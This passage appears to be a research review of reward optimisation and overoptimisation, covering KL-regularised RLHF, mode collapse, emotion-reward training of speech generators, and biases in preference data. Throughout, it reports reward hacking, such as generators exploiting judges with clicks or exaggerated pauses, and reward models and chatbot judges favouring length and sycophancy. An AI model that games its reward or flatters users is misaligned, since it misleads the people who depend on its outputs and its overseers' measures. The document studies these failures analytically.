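When β is 1, an answer that 55% of people prefer makes up 55% of the outputs. When β is 0.1, it makes up 88%, and an answer that 80% prefer makes up 99.9999%. According to Slocum et al., developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. When β is 0.01, the answer that 45% of people prefer would appear about once in 500 million outputs.

Neither answer has to be exaggerated for this to happen. If people slightly prefer answers with ordinary lists to answers without them, the policy uses lists far more often than people choose them. Some sharpening can be useful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in one widely used preference dataset, and that much of this is probably random error, which a policy shouldn't reproduce.

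The log-odds row in the table keeps its full spread, whereas this policy nearly loses one of its two answers. This is because a bell curve has no end, so the pitch of all the outputs can keep rising together, but with only two answers the probability concentrates on the better one. Real voices are somewhere in between. If a generator couldn't produce a pitch variability above 40 Hz, its outputs would move towards that limit and cluster there, becoming both caricatured and less varied.

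GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that a policy that loses variety may be doing exactly what its objective specifies. Differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so with a β of 0.001 there is effectively a single best output. They also point out that the relative probabilities of outputs with equal rewards never change. If two angry voices both receive the full reward but the reference model uses one of them 100 times as often, the best policy does so too, whatever β is. They propose raising the reward of good outputs that the reference model rarely produces until all the good ones are equally likely. That restores variety among the outputs the judge scores highly, but it can't help if those outputs are exaggerated.

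Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty causes the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues say it does, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward and says that the penalty only works against it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output that the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. The proof is correct, but a probability of one in 500 million would also meet that condition.

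The second view fits the closed form best. Without any penalty, the best policy would always produce the highest-scoring output, so the penalty preserves some variety. But a single number, β, controls both how varied the outputs are and how closely they follow the reference model. Slocum and colleagues' method gives each its own setting.

### Exaggeration and collapse together in image generators

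Image generators provide a parallel in which exaggeration and loss of variety occur together. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. To make the picture fit a label such as "cat" more clearly, developers use guidance. At each step they compute the direction in which the model would move with the label and the direction without it, then exaggerate the difference:

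$$\text{guided step} = \text{step without label} + \gamma \times (\text{step with label} - \text{step without label})$$

This is Brennan's caricature formula, with γ as k and the unlabelled picture as the norm. Guidance happens while the model generates a picture and involves no reward or training, so it can only suggest what optimisation against a judge might do.

Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, analysed cases with two classes. As guidance gets stronger, the outputs become less varied and move towards what the researchers call "archetypes", the members of the requested class that are furthest from the other class. This happens even when the classes don't overlap, so that a perfect classifier would be equally certain about every member. If the model has even small errors, strong enough guidance pushes the outputs outside the range of real data, which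 would make them distorted pictures, closer to artefacts than to caricatures.

*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact solution for a more realistic case, in which the pictures for one label form several groups, such as different poses of a cat. Guidance multiplies each group's distance from the overall average by γ. It also increases the variation within the groups, as uniform caricature would. But it also draws the outputs towards the single picture the model would make from zero starting noise, which reduces their variety. Pfrommer and colleagues found both effects in large image generators.

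### Overoptimisation

All these calculations assume that the judge's score is accurate. The larger concern is overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the outputs get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled about 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one.

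The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the small judges' scores kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the large model's score:

$$R = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to each experiment. A larger b means an earlier and steeper decline. Judges with more parameters had a smaller b, and more training data also helped. A larger policy started better than a smaller one but peaked at almost the same d.

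Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from using judges outside the range of their training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a judge may learn that longer is better without limit. In the pitch example, the log-odds score keeps rising in the same way if the judge was trained on few voices above 40 Hz.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts are the measure of quality. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

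Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move given the amount of preference data behind its judge. Their answer is that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation brings no reliable gain and risks exploiting the judge's errors. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. The formula fitted well in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, even when about a third of the labels were flipped by simulated noise. Those experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and didn't train a policy, and a 70-billion-parameter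 model again supplied the preferences.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical version of the rise and fall. It proves that an imperfect reward can still be useful if optimisation is limited enough, a result it calls "Goldilocks' Law". It also proves that a sufficiently capable system that maximises the same reward does worse than one that ignores it.

All these experiments treat the judgments of the large model, or GPT-4, as correct. Gao and his co-authors point out that this leaves out errors in the labels themselves, such as raters choosing answers that only appear to be what they want. Acted recordings raise the same problem. A small judge could agree perfectly with a larger one trained on the same actors while both were wrong about how angry people normally sound. The measured decline would then begin later than the real one, or not appear at all.

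### Bounding the reward and stopping early

The table suggests that a reward with a ceiling should reduce overshooting. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on written answers. Its method, Preference as Reward, replaces the reward model's score with the Bradley–Terry probability that a person would prefer the policy's answer to a reference answer. This is equivalent to moving from the first row of the table to the third.

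Another model, DeepSeek-V3, compared answers from Gemma2-2B, a small language model, before and after this training. After adjustment for length, the trained model won 0.1% of comparisons with the unmodified reward and 70.8% with Preference as Reward. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1, or capping the reward, also lowered the reward model's score and improved the results.

A ceiling doesn't always work. Another method in the same comparison clipped rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average, and its model won none of the comparisons. This may be because the average rises during training, which raises the ceiling too. Fu and colleagues also found that their method helped less with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each output with others in its group, as the training of EMORL-TTS does. They attribute much of the benefit to steadier training in algorithms that, unlike GRPO, have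 to predict future rewards, and that part of the benefit has nothing to do with caricature.

A bounded reward also limits only the score, so the voice can keep getting livelier. In the worked example, a livelier voice always has a slightly higher probability of being emotional, so with a small enough β the policy still ends up livelier than the actors.

Developers can also stop training early. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had the same effect on the large model's score as stopping sooner, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Fu and colleagues found that timing matters less with a bounded reward, because quality stays high for longer and developers can use the point where the reward levels off as a signal to stop.

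In the worked example with log-odds and a β of 0.5, the generator's average would pass through every value between 23 and 38 Hz if it rose smoothly, so there would be a good moment to stop optimising. Developers couldn't identify that moment from the judge's score, which rises throughout, so they would need to compare the output with real speech or ask listeners. The best stopping point may also differ between pitch and loudness, and between anger and sadness.

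Developers can use their human labels to correct the judge before optimising against it, instead of stopping optimisation early. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) takes this approach and shows that the useful outputs to label are those the policy would produce as it moves towards a high reward. For an emotion judge, that means asking listeners about voices livelier than the generator's current ones, including some that are plainly overdone.

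The closed form also suggests a reward that need not overshoot the examples. The log-odds reward overshoots because it compares emotional clips with neutral speech. If the judge instead learned to tell the actors' emotional clips from the reference model's own outputs, the best policy with a β of 1 would match the actors exactly, with an average of 31 Hz and a standard deviation of 6 Hz. With a smaller β, it would overshoot again.

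Plain imitation leads to the same end point without any reward. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four language models to imitate people's answers to three large surveys. Before this training, for three of the models, two answers from the same model were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to match as answers from two people. With enough examples, all four models came close to the human level of variety. A speech generator that imitated its recordings this faithfully would exaggerate no more than the actors did.

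## What happens when speech generators are trained on emotion rewards

i-ETTS, which Liu, Sisman and Li (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Emotional Text-to-Speech Synthesis with Improved Emotion Discriminability*, believed to be the first emotional speech generator trained by reinforcement learning, already had a reward with a ceiling. Its judge was an emotion recogniser trained on the acted corpus ESD. The reward was the share of a sample of 20 clips for which the recogniser gave the requested emotion a probability above 0.5. A clip at 51% counted as much as one at 99%. Liu and colleagues still worried that the generator might find "an unexpected way to achieve a high reward", and alternated each reward step with a step of ordinary imitation.

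The recogniser identified the requested emotion in 82.8% of i-ETTS's clips, compared with 73.8% and 78.2% for two rival systems. This is weak evidence on its own, because the same kind of recogniser had supplied the reward, but 15 listeners also preferred i-ETTS for all five emotions. The recogniser correctly identified the emotion in 90.4% of the human test recordings, so by this measure i-ETTS's speech was still less clearly emotional than that of the speakers it learned from.

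### Better recognised, but overacted?

EMORL-TTS, which receives a reward of +5 or −1 from an emotion2vec classifier, is a more recent success. Before using any rewards, Li and colleagues trained it to imitate recordings from ESD and 4,717 clips labelled happy, sad or default from a second collection, Expresso.

The intensity reward used by Li and colleagues discourages overshooting. A separate model rates each clip's valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 7, and the strength of the emotion is measured as the distance from the average neutral clip. A clip gets one point for landing in the requested band and up to one more for being near the middle of that band. Even a request for strong emotion therefore has a target, and a clip that goes past it gets less reward. But Li and colleagues also used these distances to label the studio performances that the generator learned to imitate. If they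 set the bands to suit those recordings, "strong" means strong by the standards of a studio performance.

The emphasis reward is less limited. A word marked for emphasis earns points for having the highest pitch and the most energy in its sentence, plus a bonus for how far it exceeds the sentence's average on each. The energy bonus stops growing at twice the average. The pitch bonus uses the logarithm of pitch, so no human voice could reach its ceiling, but the bonus also grows slowly. In a voice that averages 200 Hz, a word at 400 Hz gains only about 0.13 points.

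Thirty listeners named the intended emotion correctly for 76% of clips before the reward stage and 89% after it. Anger improved most, from 64% to 93%. The overall score from an emotion2vec model, from the same family as the judge, rose less, from 81% to 88%. This suggests the generator did not mainly learn to exploit flaws in emotion2vec, which should have raised the automatic score more than the human one.

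Quality ratings barely changed, from 4.92 out of 5 before training to 4.94 after. These results don't rule out overacting, because angry voices, like caricatured faces, may become easier to recognise when a generator exaggerates them. Ratings this close to 5 also leave little room for differences, and the recognition test used only clips of medium strength, while theatrical delivery is more likely in strong ones.

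### Laughter, sobs and clicks

The judge for EMORL-TTS scores finished audio. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (Gao, Du and Zhang, 2025) introduced a more direct method, DiffRO, whose judge scores the speech codes themselves. DiffRO uses Gumbel-Softmax to replace the hard choice between codes with a smooth approximation, so it can calculate how a small change to each code would alter the score. Training then adjusts the generator in the direction that raises the score fastest. This saves a lot of computing, but it also fits the generator more precisely to the judge's mistakes.

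The reward model was trained on more than 13,000 hours of speech labelled by existing models, with emotion2vec+ supplying the emotion labels. After the speech generator was trained, emotion2vec+ was also used to test it, and detected the requested emotion more often for happiness, sadness and anger in both Chinese and English. For sad Chinese speech, the figure rose from 52% to 76%. Because emotion2vec+ was used for both labelling and testing, these gains could include anything it mistakes for emotion.

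The generator also learned to add laughter, sobs and breaths, although the reward stage used no recordings labelled for emotion. In one example, it added laughter to one version of a sentence about a quiet, comfortable new neighbourhood library and an audible breath to another. The laughter looks like caricature in the second sense, a real trait in the wrong place, because few people would laugh while describing a quiet library, even happily. It isn't artefact exploitation, since happy people do laugh. Gao, Du and Zhang present the added sounds as a welcome discovery, but they don't report how often these occurred or whether listeners found them fitting.

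When a judge scores codes, a generator can also earn reward through changes that barely affect the finished audio. As a test, the researchers rewarded the generator for poor sound quality, with a target of 2 out of 5. The judge rated the resulting codes 2.20, but a separate quality model rated the finished audio 3.77, barely below its 3.84 before training. The components that turn codes into sound were trained on clean recordings, and they removed most of the noise.

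A later paper by an overlapping team did find unpleasant noises. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a generator trained with plain DiffRO produced unnatural mouth clicks and harsh plosives, the bursts of air in sounds like "p" and "t". The judge gave these noises high scores for emotion. The team corrected the judge and trained the generator again, using 10,000 Mandarin clips of one man in five emotions. Twenty native speakers rated 50 sentences from each version out of 5. The table gives the averages with 95% confidence intervals.

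| System | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2, the original generator | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| After imitating the recordings | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| After plain DiffRO | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| After RRPO, with the corrected judge | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

Wang and colleagues see the third row as a sign of reward hacking, because emotion rose while naturalness fell. The intervals make this less certain. Plain DiffRO's range for naturalness overlaps with those of all three other systems, so the fall from 3.72 to 3.61 could be chance. RRPO's range also overlaps with plain DiffRO's on emotion, and with the imitation-only version's on naturalness. RRPO is clearly ahead of the original generator on both scales, and ahead of the imitation-only version on emotion. The researchers observed the clicks but gave no count.

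The corrections to the judge address three weaknesses:

- Overconfidence. Label smoothing replaces a label of 100% angry with 92% angry and 2% for each of the other four emotions.
- Sharp boundaries between emotions. The researchers mixed a stretch of one clip into another and gave the result a blended label, weighted by the length and energy of the added stretch. Small changes to a clip are then less likely to flip the judge's answer.
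- Sensitivity to tiny distortions. During training, they calculated the small change to the judge's internal representation that would hurt its answer most, and taught it to answer correctly despite that change.

The first correction may also limit exaggeration. RRPO's reward is the negative of the judge's training loss, which includes the smoothed labels. That loss is lowest when the judge gives the requested emotion a probability of 92%, so a voice that raises the probability to 99% scores slightly worse. The team didn't test whether this made the voices less theatrical. On human recordings, the judge's accuracy rose from 64% to 82% on the Chinese half of ESD, but only from 66% to 68% on IEMOCAP. Both corpora are acted, so a judge could do better on them while still favouring a performed style.

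### Voices that go flat

Rewards can also make speech less expressive. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, trained a Korean call-centre voice to be easy to transcribe. The reward combined a speech recogniser's error rate with the probability it assigned to the correct text. The character error rate fell from 2.9% to 2.2%, but the pitch range narrowed until the speech was almost monotone. The reward didn't penalise this because a transcript doesn't record melody.

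Twenty-seven people compared pairs of clips for natural pitch and flow, and Shin and colleagues converted their 596 votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The original voice scored 1150 and the monotone one 754, the lowest of any system. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that size means listeners would choose the original about nine times in ten. Adding a reward for resembling the target speaker raised the error rate to 43%, and the generator often kept producing speech past the end of a sentence.

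The researchers then went back to the original voice and trained it on human choices instead, with 200 new preference pairs in each of three rounds. The three resulting versions were rated 1096, 1190 and 1064. All three kept far more variation than the monotone voice, but only the second beat the original, by 40 points. That corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons, which is too small a lead to be sure of with so few votes, so there is little evidence that training on human choices improved the original voice.

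*RLAIF-SPA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used automatic feedback to try to prevent flat speech. GPT-4o assigned each of 1,000 sentences a target structure, emotion, speed and tone. Another model, Qwen2-Audio, evaluated the generated speech, and each match with a target earned a reward. A separate penalty covered misheard words. When the researchers removed the rewards for matching, listeners' ratings of emotion dropped from 3.86 to 3.17 out of 5. Yang and colleagues explain that a generator trained only for accurate words becomes clear but monotonous. Their results support the claim about monotony but not the one about clarity, because word errors also rose, from 5.8% to 8.9%.

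Like other label-only rewards, this design gives the system little incentive to exaggerate. The finished system didn't produce stereotypical anger. Its emotion2vec score for anger on the ESD sentences was 0.01, though listeners rated its emotion above two competitors'.

The same flattening appears in a much larger system. In *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-TTS, which imitates a voice from a short sample, to match its delivery to the text. After a first stage of training on preference pairs, it scored 89.8 out of 100 for emotion on a benchmark, using a familiar speaker. The next stage added rewards for expressiveness, sound quality, accurate words and similarity to the speaker. The score rose to 92.3 with all four rewards but fell to 62.9 without the expressiveness reward, apparently because the other three undid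 much of what the first stage had achieved.

Developers now try to prevent this. *EmphTTS* (2026) adds an emphasis reward to keep the pitch varied. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026), which still uses a form of DiffRO, includes a diversity reward to discourage "mechanical collapse".

Emotion rewards can also flatten speech in a milder way. *HPRO* (Nie, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that separates the words in the speech codes from the style, and introduces rewards in three stages. The first compares short frames of speech with a human recording, the second tracks valence, arousal and dominance from word to word, and the third compares the emotion of the whole sentence. Adding the third stage brought the overall emotion closer to the recording's, but agreement on the word-by-word changes fell from 0.350 to 0.339. Nie and colleagues suggest that enforcing one emotion over a whole sentence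 smooths out the smaller changes within it. The drop is too small to prove this, but a speaker who sounds equally angry on every word would be a stereotype even if the anger were no stronger than normal.

Without a reward for content, word errors in their experiments rose to 13.6%, compared with 4.0% for the full system, as the generator favored emotional style over clear speech.

### Complaints of overacting

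Nie and colleagues say that a rival system, IndexTTS2, tends to sound "overly intense yet stereotyped". They attribute this to its method of predicting an emotion from the text and mapping it to a preset, not to reward training. Their 18 listeners gave IndexTTS2 the highest average rating for how well the emotion suited the words, 3.69 against 3.65 for HPRO, and the lowest for naturalness. The differences are small compared with the spread of the ratings, and the listeners did not rate intensity.

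*Aesthetics of Robot-Mediated Applied Drama* (Sanoubari, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an anti-bullying game in which three robots act out scenes for children. The robots spoke through Microsoft's Azure service, which offers emotion tags such as "sad", "terrified" and "excited". The team found that these tags often produced a stereotyped or exaggerated version of the emotion. With the "excited" tag, a line of gentle encouragement ("Sounds like a good idea, you should try it") came out fast, high-pitched and far too enthusiastic. For the most emotional scenes, the team adjusted pauses, speed and pitch by hand. The team was working with a theatre director, and its description of caricature is a good one, but it observed only the finished speech product. Acted recordings, the design of the tags or some form of reward training could each explain the exaggeration.

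AI judges may also favour livelier speech than people want. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared happy and neutral ESD recordings of the same sentence by the same speaker, asking listeners and five AI judges which had better quality. Listeners chose the happy version only 41% of the time, counting ties as half, while the judges chose it 53% of the time on average. Three of the five judges clearly favoured happy speech. The listeners heard only 15 such pairs, and they may have disliked how the ESD speakers performed happiness rather than happiness itself. Even so, a generator trained against one of those three judges would be rewarded for sounding cheerful when people would prefer it not to. Both the judges and the listeners favoured louder clips.

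Qwen3-TTS shows how far benchmark scores and listeners' ratings can diverge. Over the whole of Hu and colleagues' training, its score on the emotion benchmark rose from 18.5 to 81.2, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar speakers. Listeners' ratings of expressiveness rose only from 3.40 to 3.75 out of 5, and their ratings of naturalness fell from 4.15 to 4.00. The scales differ, so the gap doesn't prove that the benchmark favours exaggeration. Much of the gain also came before the reward stage, from preference pairs in which a Gemini speech generator had produced the chosen clip. With a familiar speaker, Qwen3-TTS reached 92.3 for emotion, above the Gemini generator's 88.2, but nobody asked listeners whether it was now overdoing the emotion.

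A reward for preserving the speaker's identity can limit how much emotion a generator expresses. According to *FlexiVoice* (2026), this reward conflicts with a reward for emotion because the usual measure of similarity also reacts to pitch and mood, so an emotional voice scores as less like the speaker. *FlexiVoice* instead uses a looser check that the speaker is the same person, which leaves more room for expression and presumably for overacting.

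### A speaking style pushed past its examples

The clearest measured overshoot concerns a speaking style rather than an emotion. In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded healthcare professionals reading Cantonese texts twice, once as they would speak to older adults and once like a newsreader. The researchers first trained a speech generator to imitate the recordings for older adults. They then trained a reward model to score those recordings above neutral speech, and optimised the generator to score highly on it. Eight people aged 66 to 83 rated how much they liked the results.

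| Speech | Silence | Total length | Pitch variation relative to the recordings | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals' recordings | 5.4 s | 19.3 s | 1.00 | 3.45 |
| Original generator | 3.4 s | 14.5 s | 0.94 | 2.53 |
| After imitation | 5.4 s | 19.6 s | 1.02 | 3.55 |
| After rewards from a fixed judge | 11.5 s | 27.6 s | 1.18 | 2.70 |
| After rewards from an updated judge | 5.4 s | 19.6 s | 1.06 | 3.78 |

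The professionals spoke slowly and paused often, and the generator trained against the fixed judge exaggerated both habits. With the original generator as the norm, its k is about 4.0 for silence and 2.8 for total length. After imitation alone, the figures are 1.0 and 1.1. The recordings were the same in both cases, so the exaggeration came from the optimisation. In one example from Han and colleagues, the fixed judge gave two versions of the exaggerated speech 3.50 and 3.67, and the real recording 2.67.

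This happened even though the researchers capped the reward by squeezing the judge's scores into a range from 0 to 1, which turns 2.67 into 0.94 and 3.67 into 0.98. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares a group of versions of the same sentence and divides each reward's distance from the group's average by the spread within the group. If all the versions score between 0.94 and 0.98, that division makes the small differences count as much as large ones would. This may be why the cap didn't stop the generator from drifting.

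To correct the reward model, the team repeatedly added the generator's outputs to the reward model's training examples, ranked below the professionals' recordings. After that, excessive pauses no longer scored well. In the last stage, the team also used 5,000 sentences from another source, and older listeners liked the finished voice best.

The experiment partly supports the third premise, because a judge trained to tell a style from neutral speech pushed a generator well past its examples. But the training set had only 89 pairs of recordings, and a judge with more data might have made fewer mistakes. Pauses are also easy to add without limit, while pitch variation, which matters more for emotion, overshot by only 18%. The professionals were speaking as they would to older adults, so the result doesn't show whether acted examples make the overshoot worse.

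### The missing experiment

For emotion, researchers have documented flattening and artefacts but have hardly measured drift towards caricature. No published experiment appears to have trained a speech generator on emotion rewards and asked listeners whether its speech had become exaggerated. None seems to have compared reward models trained on acted speech with ones trained on spontaneous speech while keeping everything else the same.

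Such an experiment would need two judges with the same design, one trained on acted clips and the other on spontaneous ones. Actors could re-enact a few thousand podcast clips from transcripts, as in the German radio experiments, and researchers could match the sound quality. Both judges would then learn from the same words and the same mixture of emotions. This would be better than comparing CREMA-D with MSP-Podcast, which wouldn't isolate the effect of acting. Researchers could repeat the experiment with clips of equal intensity, to separate the effect of acting from the effect of more strong emotion in the corpus.

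The researchers would use each judge to train a separate copy of the same generator, with the same reward formula. The generator must never have been trained to imitate acted speech. A third copy would receive no emotion reward. Since a judge trained on actors may change the generator faster, the researchers should compare the copies at several equal distances from the reference model, not just at the end of training. They should also test both a log-odds reward and a label-only reward, because the log-odds reward can overshoot even without exaggerated examples.

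The test sentences should describe events ranging from a late parcel to a death in the family. For each copy, the researchers would calculate k against spontaneous speech that neither judge was trained on, and check how much the clips vary. Listeners would hear the generated clips mixed with real and acted human ones, name the emotion in each, and say whether the delivery was too flat, about right or too dramatic.

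Existing tests come close to answering that last question. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) lowers its expressiveness score when a delivery is "too flat or too dramatic", so a low score doesn't show which fault occurred. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) tells its AI judge not to give exaggerated speech extra credit unless the exaggeration is relevant to the quality being scored. This keeps irrelevant exaggeration from raising a voice's ranking, but it doesn't measure how exaggerated the voice is.

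Li and colleagues trained EMORL-TTS on eight consumer graphics cards, so training the generator would probably cost less than making the recordings and paying the listeners. If the copy optimised against the judge trained on actors' recordings overacted more than the other copy at the same distance from the reference model, the acted examples would be the cause. If both copies overacted equally, the cause would be the optimisation, and replacing the actors' recordings would not fix it.

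## How preference data come to favour stylised answers

For the argument to hold for written answers, annotators' choices have to lean towards a style and the reward model has to overvalue it. This is easier to test in text than in speech, because a language model can rewrite an answer to change one feature and leave most of the content alone. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, structure (list formatting), jargon, sycophancy (agreement with the user) and vagueness.

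The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. For sycophancy, the questions stated an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, the questions were about research on language technology, where a good answer should be specific. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to add more of the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites, leaving out the original answer, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

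Three people compared the two versions of each answer, and the majority decided which was better. The researchers gave the same pairs to four reward models and to three chatbots prompted to pick the better answer. All four reward models had been trained on Skywork, a collection of several preference datasets.

The researchers calculated each judge's skew, the share of pairs in which it prefers the version with more of the feature, and its miscalibration, the share in which it disagrees with the human majority. A high skew is not a fault in itself, since a judge should prefer lists 90% of the time if people do.

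### Where judges and people disagree

The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models' scores therefore favoured padding but were roughly neutral on jargon, which people disliked. Across all five features, the scores conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

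Some of that 39.4% comes from disagreement among the people. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. For length the rate was 71.9%, so only about one vote in six was unanimous. Even an excellent judge would often disagree with such narrow majorities. The difference in skew is better evidence, because a gap of 26 points over 100 pairs is too large to be chance.

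The vagueness result is less secure. The three people who judged those pairs were the researchers themselves, because the questions needed expertise. In the example they print, people preferred a paragraph that names particular models and methods, while the reward model scored a string of broad topics such as "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges" higher. But the vague answer also sets out its topics under labels, like a list, so the layout may partly explain its higher score.

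People preferred the sycophantic version of an answer about 50% of the time, the reward models slightly less often, and the prompted chatbots about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who uses a chatbot as the judge would therefore reward flattery that people don't particularly want.

### A mild lean in the data, a strong one in the judge

To find out where these preferences came from, the researchers examined 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. These preferences are mild, but on the controlled pairs the reward models clearly favoured answers with more of a feature (an average correlation of +0.36 with their choices), while people slightly disliked the features overall (−0.12). Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models turn slight imbalances in their training data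 into strong preferences.

*From Lists to Emojis*, a paper on format bias, reports that adding biased data, less than 1% of the total, was enough to produce a significant bias.

Jargon is one example of how such a preference could arise. In ordinary answers, technical terms often accompany real expertise, so annotators may choose an answer for its expertise and produce preference data that also favour the terms. The controlled rewrites add the terms without the expertise. People reject these rewrites, but a reward model that has learned to associate the terms with good answers still rewards the terms.

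This explanation doesn't work as well for length. In the Skywork sample, the correlation between length and being chosen was close to that in people's choices on the controlled pairs, where they usually preferred the shorter version. The reward models' bias toward length must come from somewhere else, perhaps the language models they were built from.

The exception is structure, on which the reward models and people mostly agreed. The reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people did so about as often. Miscalibration, the rate at which the two disagreed, was only 13% to 15%. This doesn't show that the reward models distinguish appropriate lists from inappropriate ones. If the models and people had each picked the list at random 89.5% of the time, they would have disagreed on 19% of pairs, so their actual agreement is only slightly better than a shared preference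 for lists would produce.

Neither skew nor miscalibration measures how far apart two scores are. A reward model that gave every list a tiny bonus would score the list higher in nearly every controlled pair, because almost nothing else differs. What a policy learns depends on the size of the bonus relative to β, which the experiment doesn't report.

### What optimisation could do with 65.5%

The two-answer formula given earlier, for the policy that best satisfies the RLHF objective, shows that a mild preference for one style could lead a model to use it almost every time. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to answer with a list or in prose, and people prefer the list 65.5% of the time. The best policy then uses the list 65.5% of the time when β is 1 and 99.8% of the time when β is 0.1.

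A real chatbot may not reach 99.8%, because training usually stops before reaching the best policy and answers differ in more than format. A 65.5% preference corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.64 points, so a prose answer whose content scores 0.64 points higher cancels the list's advantage.

The 65.5% is also an average over very different questions. Suppose people prefer lists 90% of the time for half of all questions, such as requests for instructions, and 41% of the time for the other half, which still averages 65.5%. If the reward model has learned this difference, the best policy with a β of 0.1 uses lists for nearly all of the first half and about 3% of the second. That is 51% overall, which is less often than people chose them. If the reward model has learned only the average, the policy uses lists for almost every question, including ones like "Should I call my sister back?"

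### A taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a more general bias in preference data. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have met before and trust text that is easy to read. Zhang and colleagues argue that annotators therefore favour typical answers, and call this typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by its probability under a base model, a language model that has not yet had any training on preferences. The reward that fits annotators' choices then has two parts (leaving out a noise term):

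$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The first part is how good answer y really is for prompt x. The second part grows with the answer's probability under the base model, π_ref. The strength of this bias is α, and if α is zero, annotators don't care how familiar an answer is.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair would be rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

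Matching answers for correctness does not control for other kinds of quality. If two answers are equally correct, the clearer and better organised one is probably also easier for a language model to predict, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for good writing.

In a second test, five base models assigned the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model and the dataset. This is weaker evidence, because chosen answers may be both better and more probable. The tendency to choose more probable answers isn't confined to human annotators, since it also appeared in the one dataset of the four that GPT-4 had labelled. The paper describes the labels in another of the four, Skywork, as "hybrid", so the 65.5% preference for structure may not be purely human either.

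Putting the two-part reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

With an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. If two jokes are equally good and the base model is twice as likely to tell the first as the second, the best policy would be about 100 times as likely to tell the first.

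However, the estimate of 0.57 doesn't fit this formula, because it comes from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two jokes of 100 tokens each, the matching α is 0.0057. The exponent is then about 1.06, so a joke that was twice as likely as the other becomes 2.1 times as likely. The exponent gets close to 6.7 only for answers of about one token, such as the name of a US state. The bias looks real, but these estimates don't show that it causes most of the loss of variety in longer answers.

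Collecting more labels wouldn't remove the bias towards conventional answers. Skobelev and colleagues note that a reward model that fitted people's choices perfectly would still reproduce it. They also caution that a loss of variety is not inevitable, since some fine-tuned models give more varied answers than people do.

### Bland answers and overused ones

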